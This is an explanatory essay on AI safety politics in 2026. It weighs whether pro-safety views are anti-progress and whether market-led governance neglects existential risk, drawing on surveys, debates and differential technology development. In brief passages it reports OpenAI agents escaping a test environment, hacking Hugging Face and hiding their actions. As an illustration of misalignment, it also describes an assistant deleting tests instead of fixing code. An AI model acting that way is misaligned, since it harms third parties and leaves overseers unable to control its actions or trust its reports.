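# Does Being Pro-Safety Mean Being Anti-Progress, and Does Trusting the Private Sector Mean Ignoring Existential Risk?

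## What do the two claims say, and what would make them true?

Debates over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) concern two main questions: how fast companies should develop the technology, and who should prevent it from doing great harm. In September 2026 both questions became central to American politics. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, but President Donald Trump refused, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) had traced the rival plans of company heads to a disagreement over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

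People in these debates often make two claims about their opponents. The anti-progress claim is that anyone who fears an AI catastrophe must be against progress. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known version of it in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed existential risk among the enemies of progress. The complacency claim is that anyone who would leave AI safety to companies and markets cannot be taking the danger of human extinction seriously. Both claims use words that people understand in several ways, so evidence for one version of a claim may have no bearing on another.

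### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples would be an engineered pandemic that killed everyone, or a worldwide dictatorship that people survived but could never remove. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey study from Harvard.

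Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If a user asks a programming assistant to make a program pass its tests, a misaligned assistant might delete the tests instead of repairing the program. Misalignment in this sense is harm from a system acting on aims nobody intended. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* reported a serious case from July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a secure test environment, hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. Misuse is harm from people using AI to do damage. People already use AI to make fake sexual images of real people, the subject of a bill that Senator Dick Durbin has pushed in the US Congress. Using AI to design a biological weapon would be far worse.

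The most serious fears are about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some of the researchers who introduced the term in 2023 wrote in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that they meant models capable enough to severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or by evading human control. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026, according to Axios.

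An externality is a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The Hugging Face break-in was one, since OpenAI chose to run the test and another company suffered the attack. Much of the complacency claim rests on this idea. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on prevention than the people at risk would want. With extinction, nearly everyone at risk is outside the company, including people not yet born.

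"Safety" has a wide and a narrow meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, defends the wide one, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. It criticises the narrow one, which describes the field only in terms of catastrophes from future systems. The anti-progress claim is mostly about people who worry about those catastrophes, though Andreessen's manifesto also targeted "tech ethics" and "risk management", as Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* noted.

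### What "progress" can mean

People use the word "progress" for three different things. The pace of capability is how fast AI systems become able to do more. Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces. Progress in the strict sense is lasting improvement in human lives. Using one word for all three can make the anti-progress claim look obvious.

One argument against pausing AI development uses "progress" in two senses. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. An opponent might reason that progress saves lives, that the pause would delay progress, and that its supporters are therefore willing to let people die. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue in much this way. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* summarises their view as the belief that slowing progress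 in any way means losing lives that technology would have saved. In the first step of the argument, "progress" means better medicine, cleaner water and the like. In the second, it means advances in AI capability, which a pause in training would directly delay. The conclusion follows only if six months of lost capability would mean fewer lives saved, which is what the two sides dispute.

The missing premise might be true. New technology has on the whole made people healthier and richer, and an accelerationist can fairly ask why AI should be an exception. But greater capability brings progress only if people use it, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds, with the large economic and social effects taking decades. If that is right, a six-month delay in training would not necessarily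 delay the benefits by six months. The benefits also have to outweigh the harms. In the extreme case, a system that killed everyone would end progress, however large an advance in capability it was.

Safety advocates can make the opposite mistake by assuming that if a pause would do no lasting damage to human lives, it would not reduce growth either. Someone who loses a job or a treatment in the meantime also has a real complaint.

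### What "trusting the private sector" can mean

Some people who trust the private sector expect AI companies to behave well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended this view in September 2026, arguing that users would not want agents that ignored their instructions and that companies faced liability if their systems caused harm. Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security.

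Others expect governments to do worse than companies, as Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). They can hold this view without thinking well of companies.

Still others favour market tools such as liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one causes), insurance and private audits, though they may trust companies very little. Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley co-sponsor a bill that would class AI systems as products, so that people could sue when a system harms them. The New York Times counts Hawley among the most prominent Republican sceptics of AI, and he has opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

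The complacency claim is strongest against people who expect companies to behave well, because that expectation makes other safeguards seem unnecessary. It is weaker against people who think the outlook is poor whoever is in charge. Supporters of liability are hardly complacent, since they want companies to be afraid of causing harm, but their remedy would fail after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

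### Four readings

Both claims state that people with one view must lack another. The "must" can be logical, psychological, practical or political.

On the logical reading, nobody can consistently support both safety and progress, or both trust the private sector and take existential risk seriously. Confirming either claim would take a proof of the contradiction. A single coherent position that combines the two views would refute it, even if nobody has ever held that position. Against the anti-progress claim, someone could believe that technology has greatly improved human lives, that frontier AI carries a small chance of ending them all, and that society should slow frontier models while speeding up other inventions. If the chance is negligible or the remedy foolish, this position is mistaken but still consistent. It would be contradictory only if supporting progress meant wanting every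 technology as fast as possible, which would make the anti-progress claim true by definition. Against the complacency claim, someone could believe that AI may cause extinction, that governments would increase the danger by racing one another, and that companies under threat of lawsuits would reduce it. Any of these beliefs could be false without making the position inconsistent.

Finding someone who holds both views doesn't prove that the views are compatible, because people often hold inconsistent views. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) observed that American adults who wanted more government welfare services tended to be the ones most insistent on lower taxes. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes something similar in AI policy. Many of the leading players want to believe in both slowing AI down to keep control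 of it and racing to beat China, though these require opposite policies.

The psychological reading is that people who hold one view rarely hold the other. A few counterexamples cannot refute "rarely", so testing this claim requires surveys. Converse's measure, "constraint", is how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. To apply it here, a pollster would ask the same people how much they fear extinction from AI and what they think of new technology in general, or of government regulation, and then check how well one answer predicts the other. In a national poll of July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did, but those percentages can't test the claim because they cover only the danger and don't show what the respondents think of technology.

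Even a strong correlation could have little to do with the content of the beliefs. Temperament may be part of the cause, as a speaker in Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* suspected in the case of effective altruists and the progress movement. Converse thought social causes mattered most, because people in similar positions share interests and adopt ideas in packages, learning which ideas go together without learning why. These packages can surprise outsiders. The Shakers, a celibate religious community that had withdrawn from secular life, prized technology and built a prototype of the washing machine, though to visitors they looked like the Amish, who are wary of modern technology. Converse also held that beliefs are more closely linked among political elites than among voters, so a close link between two opinions in Silicon Valley would be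 poor evidence of the same link in the public.

On the practical reading, both claims mean that acting on one view damages what the other is meant to protect, whatever its holders believe. The anti-progress claim would be true in this sense if the rules and delays that safety advocates obtain did more harm by holding back improvements in people's lives than good by preventing disasters. It would be false if they held back little, or if people adopted AI faster because they had reason to trust it. The complacency claim would be true if companies answerable only to customers, investors, insurers and courts ran a clearly higher risk of catastrophe than they would under public control. A fair test compares them with governments as they are, not with an ideal regulator. Single episodes provide little evidence either way. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported that OpenAI, after its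 security incidents, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a setback for safety, but the pause followed a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would act on a danger that only its own staff could see.

On the political reading, supporting one view strengthens people who oppose the other, whatever the supporter intends. A technology enthusiast who campaigns for rules on frontier models may end up helping Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on new AI data centres. An economist who distrusts regulators may help Trump, who has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Both sides also have large donors. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI back a political committee that has raised more than $75 million against AI regulation, while Anthropic put $20 million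 into the opposing side, according to Xataka. An Agence France-Presse survey of the camps in The Standard reported that accelerationists accuse "doomers" of being a front for companies hoping to crush their rivals with regulation. Testing the political reading would require finding out which bills passed, with whose votes, and which firms profited, because spending totals are evidence that rival camps exist but not of whom a particular argument helps.

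### A grid of positions

Newspapers that mapped the debate in September 2026 mostly used a single line. The New York Times sorted executives by whether they wanted to slow down or speed up, and politicians by whether they wanted to regulate. Agence France-Presse put doomers at one end, accelerationists at the other and cautious large companies between them. A single line merges how worried people are with whom they would rely on, so the grid below separates the two. "Market-led" means relying on companies, customers, investors, insurers and courts more than on licensing or state control.

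| | Market-led | State-led |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried about existential risk** | Alexandr Wang, Meta | David Krueger, University of Montreal |
| **Not worried about existential risk** | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Timnit Gebru, Distributed AI Research Institute |

Krueger, who researches AI safety, told The Indian Express that the companies' work "could kill us all" and called for an indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. Amodei falls in the same category but proposes a milder remedy, "pacing", which means slowing the growth of frontier capability, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, Altman and Musk all ask for a slower pace while running companies that build frontier models. Anyone who claims that being pro-safety means being anti-progress has to treat these three as exceptions or as insincere.

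Huang, whose company makes most of the chips for AI, regards safety as an engineering problem and expects market pressure to hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Even his lack of worry has limits, since he has also said that companies should slow down if they believe their own systems are becoming uncontrollable.

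Gebru represents a group that the newspaper maps largely left out. Many researchers in AI ethics argue that attention to unlikely future catastrophes draws money and talent away from work on the harms AI already causes, above all to marginalised communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Gebru and three co-authors rejected its focus on hypothetical dangers and called for regulation to enforce transparency.

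Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is a counterexample to the complacency claim that trusting the private sector means ignoring existential risk. Wang has singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones, as one of the most likely ways for people to lose control of AI. According to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*, Wang relies on liability, outside evaluators and customers who would leave for better-aligned models to provide protection. Wang also co-wrote a strategy paper that calls superintelligence the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb. The example is imperfect because Wang has also argued for deterrence between states, which no market provides. Meta gains from the argument against regulation, which is a reason to doubt Wang's motive but does not make the position incoherent.

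Narayanan and Kapoor don't clearly fit in any cell. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent, and they expect drastic measures against it to make matters worse. Yet they want public policy to make society more resilient to catastrophic risks.

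## Are people who worry about AI risk hostile to technology?

The psychological version of the anti-progress claim is that people who fear an AI catastrophe probably dislike technology in general. People on both sides were arguing about this years before the 2026 dispute over slowing AI down.

### Andreessen's case

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth, which can come only from population growth, natural resources or technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He argues that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has and eventually collapses. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while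 the rest goes to everyone else. He considers AI the most important technology because he sees it as a universal problem solver, able to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other common causes. He therefore believes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

In a section called "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. He says it operates under names that include existential risk, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management, as well as sustainability, social responsibility and "de-growth". The only safety idea he argues against at any length is the precautionary principle. Under its stricter versions, society holds back a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. He objects that this rule would have prevented nearly all progress since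 people first used fire. He also blames it for holding back civilian nuclear power, and thinks doing so was perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime. He traces many of the other ideas to Communism. He writes that the people who hold them suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage that has given them mistaken values.

That last step is the psychological claim, and Andreessen offers no evidence for it. He names no one who fits the description and does not discuss the reasons people give for thinking that AI could cause extinction. His argument about lost lives would apply to safety advocates of any temperament, so it does not support the psychological claim.

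At least one critic, Marcus, rejected the description outright. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he called himself a techno-optimist too, and wrote that optimism means working for a good future instead of declaring it inevitable. A longer argument between two movements provides better evidence than one man's account of himself.

### Two movements in one car

Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of them put existential risk first. Effective altruism has close ties to AI safety, so Andreessen's diagnosis should fit its members if it fits anyone. Members of the progress movement, also called progress studies, believe that science, technology and growth have done more for human wellbeing than anything else, and they want to learn how to keep them going.

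In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, posted on a forum used by people worried about existential risk, Jason Crawford (2021), founder of the progress organisation The Roots of Progress, compared humanity to a car on the highway of progress. In his account, both they and the progress movement think the trip is good and that faster is better as long as the car does not crash. People worried about existential risk want a firmer grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates, while the progress movement thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to fix that first. But some conversations had left Crawford with the impression that people worried about existential risk considered all new technology bad until someone could show that it made extinction less likely, and he asked them whether they did.

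Most of those who replied said no. One, who called reducing existential risk the cause of their life, was also "strongly in favor" of more progress. Another said the difference was one of priorities, because the world already spends about 2% of its output on research and development and almost nothing on preventing extinction. This commenter thought faster technology was probably good on balance, but that the next dollar would do more good on prevention. A third considered each technology separately, and favoured delaying the parts of synthetic biology that could most help someone make a weapon, but thought that energy, agriculture and most of medicine had little bearing on existential risk. The same commenter thought that in 2021 money would do far more good in alignment research than in a diffuse effort to slow AI.

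Crawford had suspected that many effective altruists thought his movement was harming the world. After the replies, he wondered whether most of them just thought it was unimportant. The commenters chose to reply, and they were answering a courteous guest, so nobody can estimate from them how common hostility is, but they were the kind of people who are said to be anti-progress.

Crawford's suspicion had some basis, though. He had asked whether any sacrifice would be too great, because he feared a "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome justifies giving up anything. One commenter said that in the abstract they would accept a 10,000-year delay in progress to cut existential risk by 0.001%, but added that in practice nobody can tell what such a small reduction looks like. Another refused to delay technology by ten million years for the same reduction, because everyone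 alive would lose the longer lives that technology might bring. Someone can make the first trade without disliking technology, but an opponent can fairly point out that they give progress little weight.

### What the two movements disagree about

Crawford returned to the dispute in a 2024 dialogue with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, who took the side of effective altruism. He suggested that effective altruists think of progress as almost unstoppable. On that view, opposing it as hard as they can might delay it by a decade or two, giving them time to prevent extinction, with little danger of stopping it for good. His own movement thinks progress is fragile. Most inventive periods in history were short and died out, the Industrial Revolution was the first to keep going, and by his account technological and economic progress has slowed over the past fifty years. If he is right, even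 well-meant efforts to slow progress could do lasting damage.

History supports him about progress in general, but progress in AI need not slow down just because it has slowed elsewhere in the economy. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could start to advance faster than anyone can understand or control.

The two movements also disagree about whether anyone can assign the risk a probability. Effective altruists often state a "p(doom)", their probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Members of the progress movement are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which means uncertainty that cannot be expressed as probabilities. Collier conceded that people who quote a p(doom) may be talking about different outcomes, such as extinction or a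 future in which AI keeps humans on Earth as if in a nature reserve, and that a precise figure can look more rigorous than it is. But she thought calling the risk unknowable went too far, since most of the arguments concern systems that already exist and what they might do within years or decades. Knightian uncertainty would not favour Crawford's side anyway, because someone who cannot say how likely a disaster is has no more reason to carry on than to stop.

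A third disagreement, over how long civilisation will last, came up on the forum in 2021. A commenter compared two kinds of journey. On a holiday, time is short, so a faster driver sees more sights. For a family moving to a new home for good, arriving late matters little compared with crashing. The commenter associated the holiday with the economist Tyler Cowen, who they said believed that humanity is almost certain to die out within about a thousand years. On that view, a ten-year delay would use up 1% of the remaining time, and preventing one catastrophe would only leave people exposed to the next. If civilisation could last a million years, the same delay would use up 0.001%. Crawford suspected that a moral difference also mattered. He was more sympathetic than many effective altruists to an ethics centred on people who already exist, and said he might care less about speed if those people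 were already immortal.

Another commenter built a toy model of the dispute. Every large project in the world economy has a quality Q, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across projects. A good project, with Q above zero, produces value V = Q³. A bad one, with Q below zero, produces a negative value, V = Q⁷. The larger exponent reflects the assumption that destroying the world is easier than improving it. For example, a project with Q = 2 adds 8 units of value, while one with Q = −2 destroys 128. If the average project lies 0.6 standard deviations above zero, the expected value is slightly negative and society should slow down, but at 0.7 it is slightly positive and society should speed up. The commenter invented the numbers, so the model can't show which policy is right, but it illustrates how two people who like technology equally could reach opposite conclusions because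 of a difference too small for either to measure.

Effective altruism and the progress movement agree on more than their policies suggest. Collier said that many effective altruists are "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists". She recalled wondering who might pay for a study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Effective altruists wanted it as a defence against engineered pandemics. She guessed that the progress movement would want it because ordinary colds and flu make workers less productive, and about two days later Crawford posted that argument.

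Crawford did not dispute that. He warned instead that they could become "neo-Luddites" in effect, whatever they felt. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) He was thinking of proposals such as agencies that must approve AI systems before release, licences for chips and training runs, and a worldwide tracking system to enforce them. But he supported thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He also thought effective altruists paid too little attention to the many people outside both movements who really do see little value in technology, and who might use alarm about one danger to stop much else.

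Collier admitted that this could happen. She thought that reasonable fears of nuclear weapons had helped produce terrible overregulation of nuclear power in the United States, and that people who raise an alarm have little control over how strongly others react. Crawford's charge thus differs from Andreessen's diagnosis because it concerns the practical and political effects of safety advocacy, which could be bad even if every advocate loved technology.

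### Dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) that the label "anti-technology" fits AI safety advocates badly. The advocates she knows, she says, are early adopters who admire the Industrial Revolution. They are not especially cautious by temperament and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks critics keep using the label because they are provoked by the advocates' taste for control.

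Toner takes the idea from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasted dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, a regulated and engineered world that values stability. Stasists want someone to be in charge, and they expect people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions. So a person can be enthusiastic about machines and still want someone to control who may build them. Andreessen lists Postrel among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, so her distinction is a fair way to restate his complaint.

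Toner's first example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares possible inventions to balls in an urn, which may contain a black ball, a technology that would destroy civilisation once someone had invented it. He argues that to survive every such invention, civilisation would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before the invention appeared. Toner isn't sure whether he was recommending this or only exploring what could happen. Either way, she thinks many parts of the AI safety community share the paper's underlying attitude that only top-down control can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology.

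Toner finds stasis in more ordinary proposals too. Safety advocates long assumed that the world would be safer with few leading AI projects, perhaps only one, because a small number could coordinate more easily and governments could watch them more closely. Many have tried to prevent misuse by limiting who has access to dangerous technology. In 2023 they pushed for licences to train frontier models. Toner examined the idea at two workshops she helped run that August and judged it unworkable, at least at the time. She also dislikes asking for a "theory of victory", because it directs everyone towards a single end state chosen in advance.

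Someone who believes in black balls will ask what the alternative is. Toner answers that if a pure black ball exists, humanity is probably doomed whatever it does. She expects more dangerous inventions to be grey than black, meaning that the harm depends partly on how society handles them. She also objects that plans made for a black ball ignore the damage they would do if there isn't one. Her argument is a good reason not to treat every risky technology as the worst case. It is less useful to someone who has concluded that superhuman AI is the worst case, and Toner says she has no solution to offer.

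Toner does not side with the accelerationists. Postrel's ideal depends on people being able to experiment, compete and change course. If AI systems made all the decisions while humans were dead or powerless, society would not be dynamic, however inventive the machines were. Anyone who shares Postrel's values therefore has a reason to fear uncontrolled AI. A safety plan that prevented uncontrolled AI by giving one project power over everyone else would fail by the same standard. Toner sees more promise in measures such as transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits, which let many people find and correct mistakes. She notes that safety advocates have begun to list concentrated power among the existential risks.

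### What the surveys found

Toner and Crawford were describing people they had met. Recent surveys reached far more people, although they tested only parts of the psychological claim.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. When asked whether a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. The shares who found the risk plausible and who were hopeful add up to about 112%, so at least 12% of the researchers must have been both. The overlap may be far larger, and a small online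 sample may not represent the field.

The results for company staff are more lopsided. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for a slowdown, with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The samples included 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The questions were about what AI will be able to do, though, and a person can expect AI to be very capable and still dread it. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

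*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for tools to pace AI development, opens by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Its signatories expressed both hope and fear, and are hard to describe as resenting technology. They had chosen to work at AI companies, though, so it is no surprise that they like technology, and they do not represent everyone who worries about AI risk.

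Whether people worry about AI risk may depend more on what they know than on how they feel about technology. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that people start to worry once they learn the arguments, or equally that worried people go looking for the arguments. The paper clearly favours the first explanation, and compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science.

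Caution about AI is much more common among the public. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found experts far more positive than US adults about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, though both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed a "night and day" gap between the two groups in an interview with Robert Wiblin. She also described people who readily use AI for everyday chores but fear what it will do to society.

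Many Americans also want AI development to slow down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the non-profit that organised the 2023 pause letter, reported that nearly three-quarters of US adults support "slow, heavily regulated development" of advanced AI. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Each poll combined two things in one question, so respondents could not say that they wanted regulation but did not mind the speed, or that they wanted the ban but not the pause.

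Most of the public fears AI for reasons other than extinction. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 Americans from late 2025, in which 64% feared that AI would eliminate jobs. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, 56% feared losing the ability to think for themselves, and 27% feared a rogue AI, the least common worry on the list. When the pollsters asked for people's three greatest hopes for AI, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer, and 23% included technological progress for its own sake. Majority support for slowing AI down is therefore poor evidence about people who fear extinction, because most of those supporters may be thinking of their jobs.

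Some of AI's fiercest opponents don't believe it poses an existential danger. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes left-wing writers who loathe AI and insist it is too feeble to matter much. The novelist Cory Doctorow, for example, calls it a "spicy autocomplete machine". The company staff, by contrast, fear losing control of AI but don't dislike it.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reported that hope and alarm about AI mostly coexisted within each person instead of dividing people into camps. The report was based on interviews with users of Anthropic's Claude model in 159 countries, so it left out everyone who avoids Claude, including those most hostile to AI.

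### The missing quadrant

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, suggest looking elsewhere for resistance to progress. They sort people by whether they take each of two things seriously: AI's power to transform society, and the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organisational habits, that stand between a capable AI and any change in people's lives.

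People who believe in AI's power but overlook the bottlenecks are "technological determinists". They include many heads of AI companies, including those who predict a century of progress within a few years. They also include some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing AI's capabilities because they too expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. On this account, accelerationists and people who fear extinction agree about what the technology can do but disagree about whether to welcome it.

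The opposite group sees the bottlenecks and wants to keep them. It treats today's professions, organisations and rules as fixed, and expects technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but they think this group impedes progress when it defends the status quo for its own sake. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

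They place themselves in the quadrant for people who take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. They think few people belong there, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work from that position. The chart is partly an advertisement for STABL, and they give no figures for how many people belong in each quadrant.

Their example from medicine is still useful. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A defender of the status quo replies only that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how to make the trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. If trials are what delays new treatments, someone who wanted to slow frontier models and speed up drug testing could bring cures sooner than an accelerationist who ignored testing.

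## Can technology be steered rather than slowed?

Someone who wants faster drug trials and slower development of frontier AI models is treating technologies as separate things that can advance at different paces. The general form of this view is called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002).

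### Why the order matters

Bostrom began by arguing that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, because the world has many independent governments and limited means of watching them. Some bans work well enough even when people break them. For example, a few firms cheating on a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals will not ruin the ozone layer. But Bostrom was also thinking of microscopic robots that could copy themselves in the wild, and a single breach of a ban on those could kill everyone.

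He therefore looked at the timing and order in which technologies arrive, which governments and funders can influence. He wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The aim is to shorten what he called the period of vulnerability, the time between the arrival of a weapon and a working defence.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the speed of progress. Suppose a weapon will arrive in six years and the defence against it in ten, with a 2% chance each year in between that someone uses the weapon. The chance of disaster over those four years is about 8%. If all technology moved twice as fast, the gap would shrink to two years and the chance to about 4%. At half speed, the gap would grow to eight years and the chance to about 15%. But if funders brought the defence forward by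 two years and regulators delayed the weapon by two, both would arrive in year eight, closing the gap with hardly any change in the overall pace. This invented example assumes that a defence exists and that no second weapon follows, and economists' models of growth and risk treat overall speed more carefully.

Bostrom's position is hard to describe as anti-progress. By his definition, a civilisation that permanently stopped developing technology would already have suffered an existential disaster. He also wrote that without technology, the chance of avoiding one would be nil. His view is therefore a counterexample to the claim that being pro-safety logically entails being anti-progress. But if dangerous nanotechnology arrived before any defence, he wanted strict temporary limits on its use, and he would have accepted a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused them.

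### An example from biology

In *Which Future?* (2026), the scientist Michael Nielsen describes AI models that learn from genetic data and may one day let a researcher specify the properties of a virus and receive a design. Doctors would benefit, because some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. The same ability would help someone who wanted to start a pandemic.

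Developers have tried to separate the two uses. The Arc Institute trained its Evo 2 model on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and the model performed very badly when asked to generate human viruses. Nielsen thinks that further training on the missing viruses would almost certainly undo this safeguard, and that gene therapy companies have a good commercial reason to do that training. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to give much more help with pandemic agents.

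Suppose cheap pathogen design arrives before defences against it. An attacker orders the DNA for a new virus from a company that doesn't check its orders. According to Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), a laboratory could already make and ship a sequence within five days. Nobody is testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses, so doctors notice the outbreak only when patients fill the hospitals. Work on a vaccine starts after the virus has reached many countries.

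The attacker has a harder time if the defences arrive first. The DNA company screens the order against known dangerous sequences and may refuse it. If the screening misses the design because it is too new, wastewater monitoring may still detect the virus while few people have it. Laboratories then start on a vaccine with equipment they already own. Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, imagined the later stages in his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025). In his story, set in 2042, scientists sequence a new virus and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Air filters have already cut transmission so far that the outbreak dies out within two months, although only 60% of people wear masks and stay at home when their testers detect the virus.

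Buterin later put rough numbers on such defences in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He guessed that cleaner air could divide transmission by 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5, which together would divide it by 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with these defences each case would infect about one other person or fewer. The calculation assumes that almost everyone has the equipment and that each measure works equally well alongside the others. Both assumptions are generous, but less effective defences could still stop most diseases.

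The order in which technologies are developed also matters because nobody can take back published knowledge. Bostrom described Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the results soon appeared in the open scientific literature. Bostrom took this as a warning that vaccines might not keep pace with weapons.

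### Later versions

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote *Differential technology development* (2022) for governments and other researchers because they thought the idea of steering technology had stayed within too small a community. Their model was climate policy, in which governments helped low-emission technologies arrive sooner. A low-emission power source is a substitute, because it provides the same benefit as a higher-emission one at less risk. They also wanted to advance defensive technologies, such as vaccines, and safety technologies, such as a lock that stops a DNA synthesiser from making dangerous sequences. Their approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. They concluded that both are sometimes possible, and that steering can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

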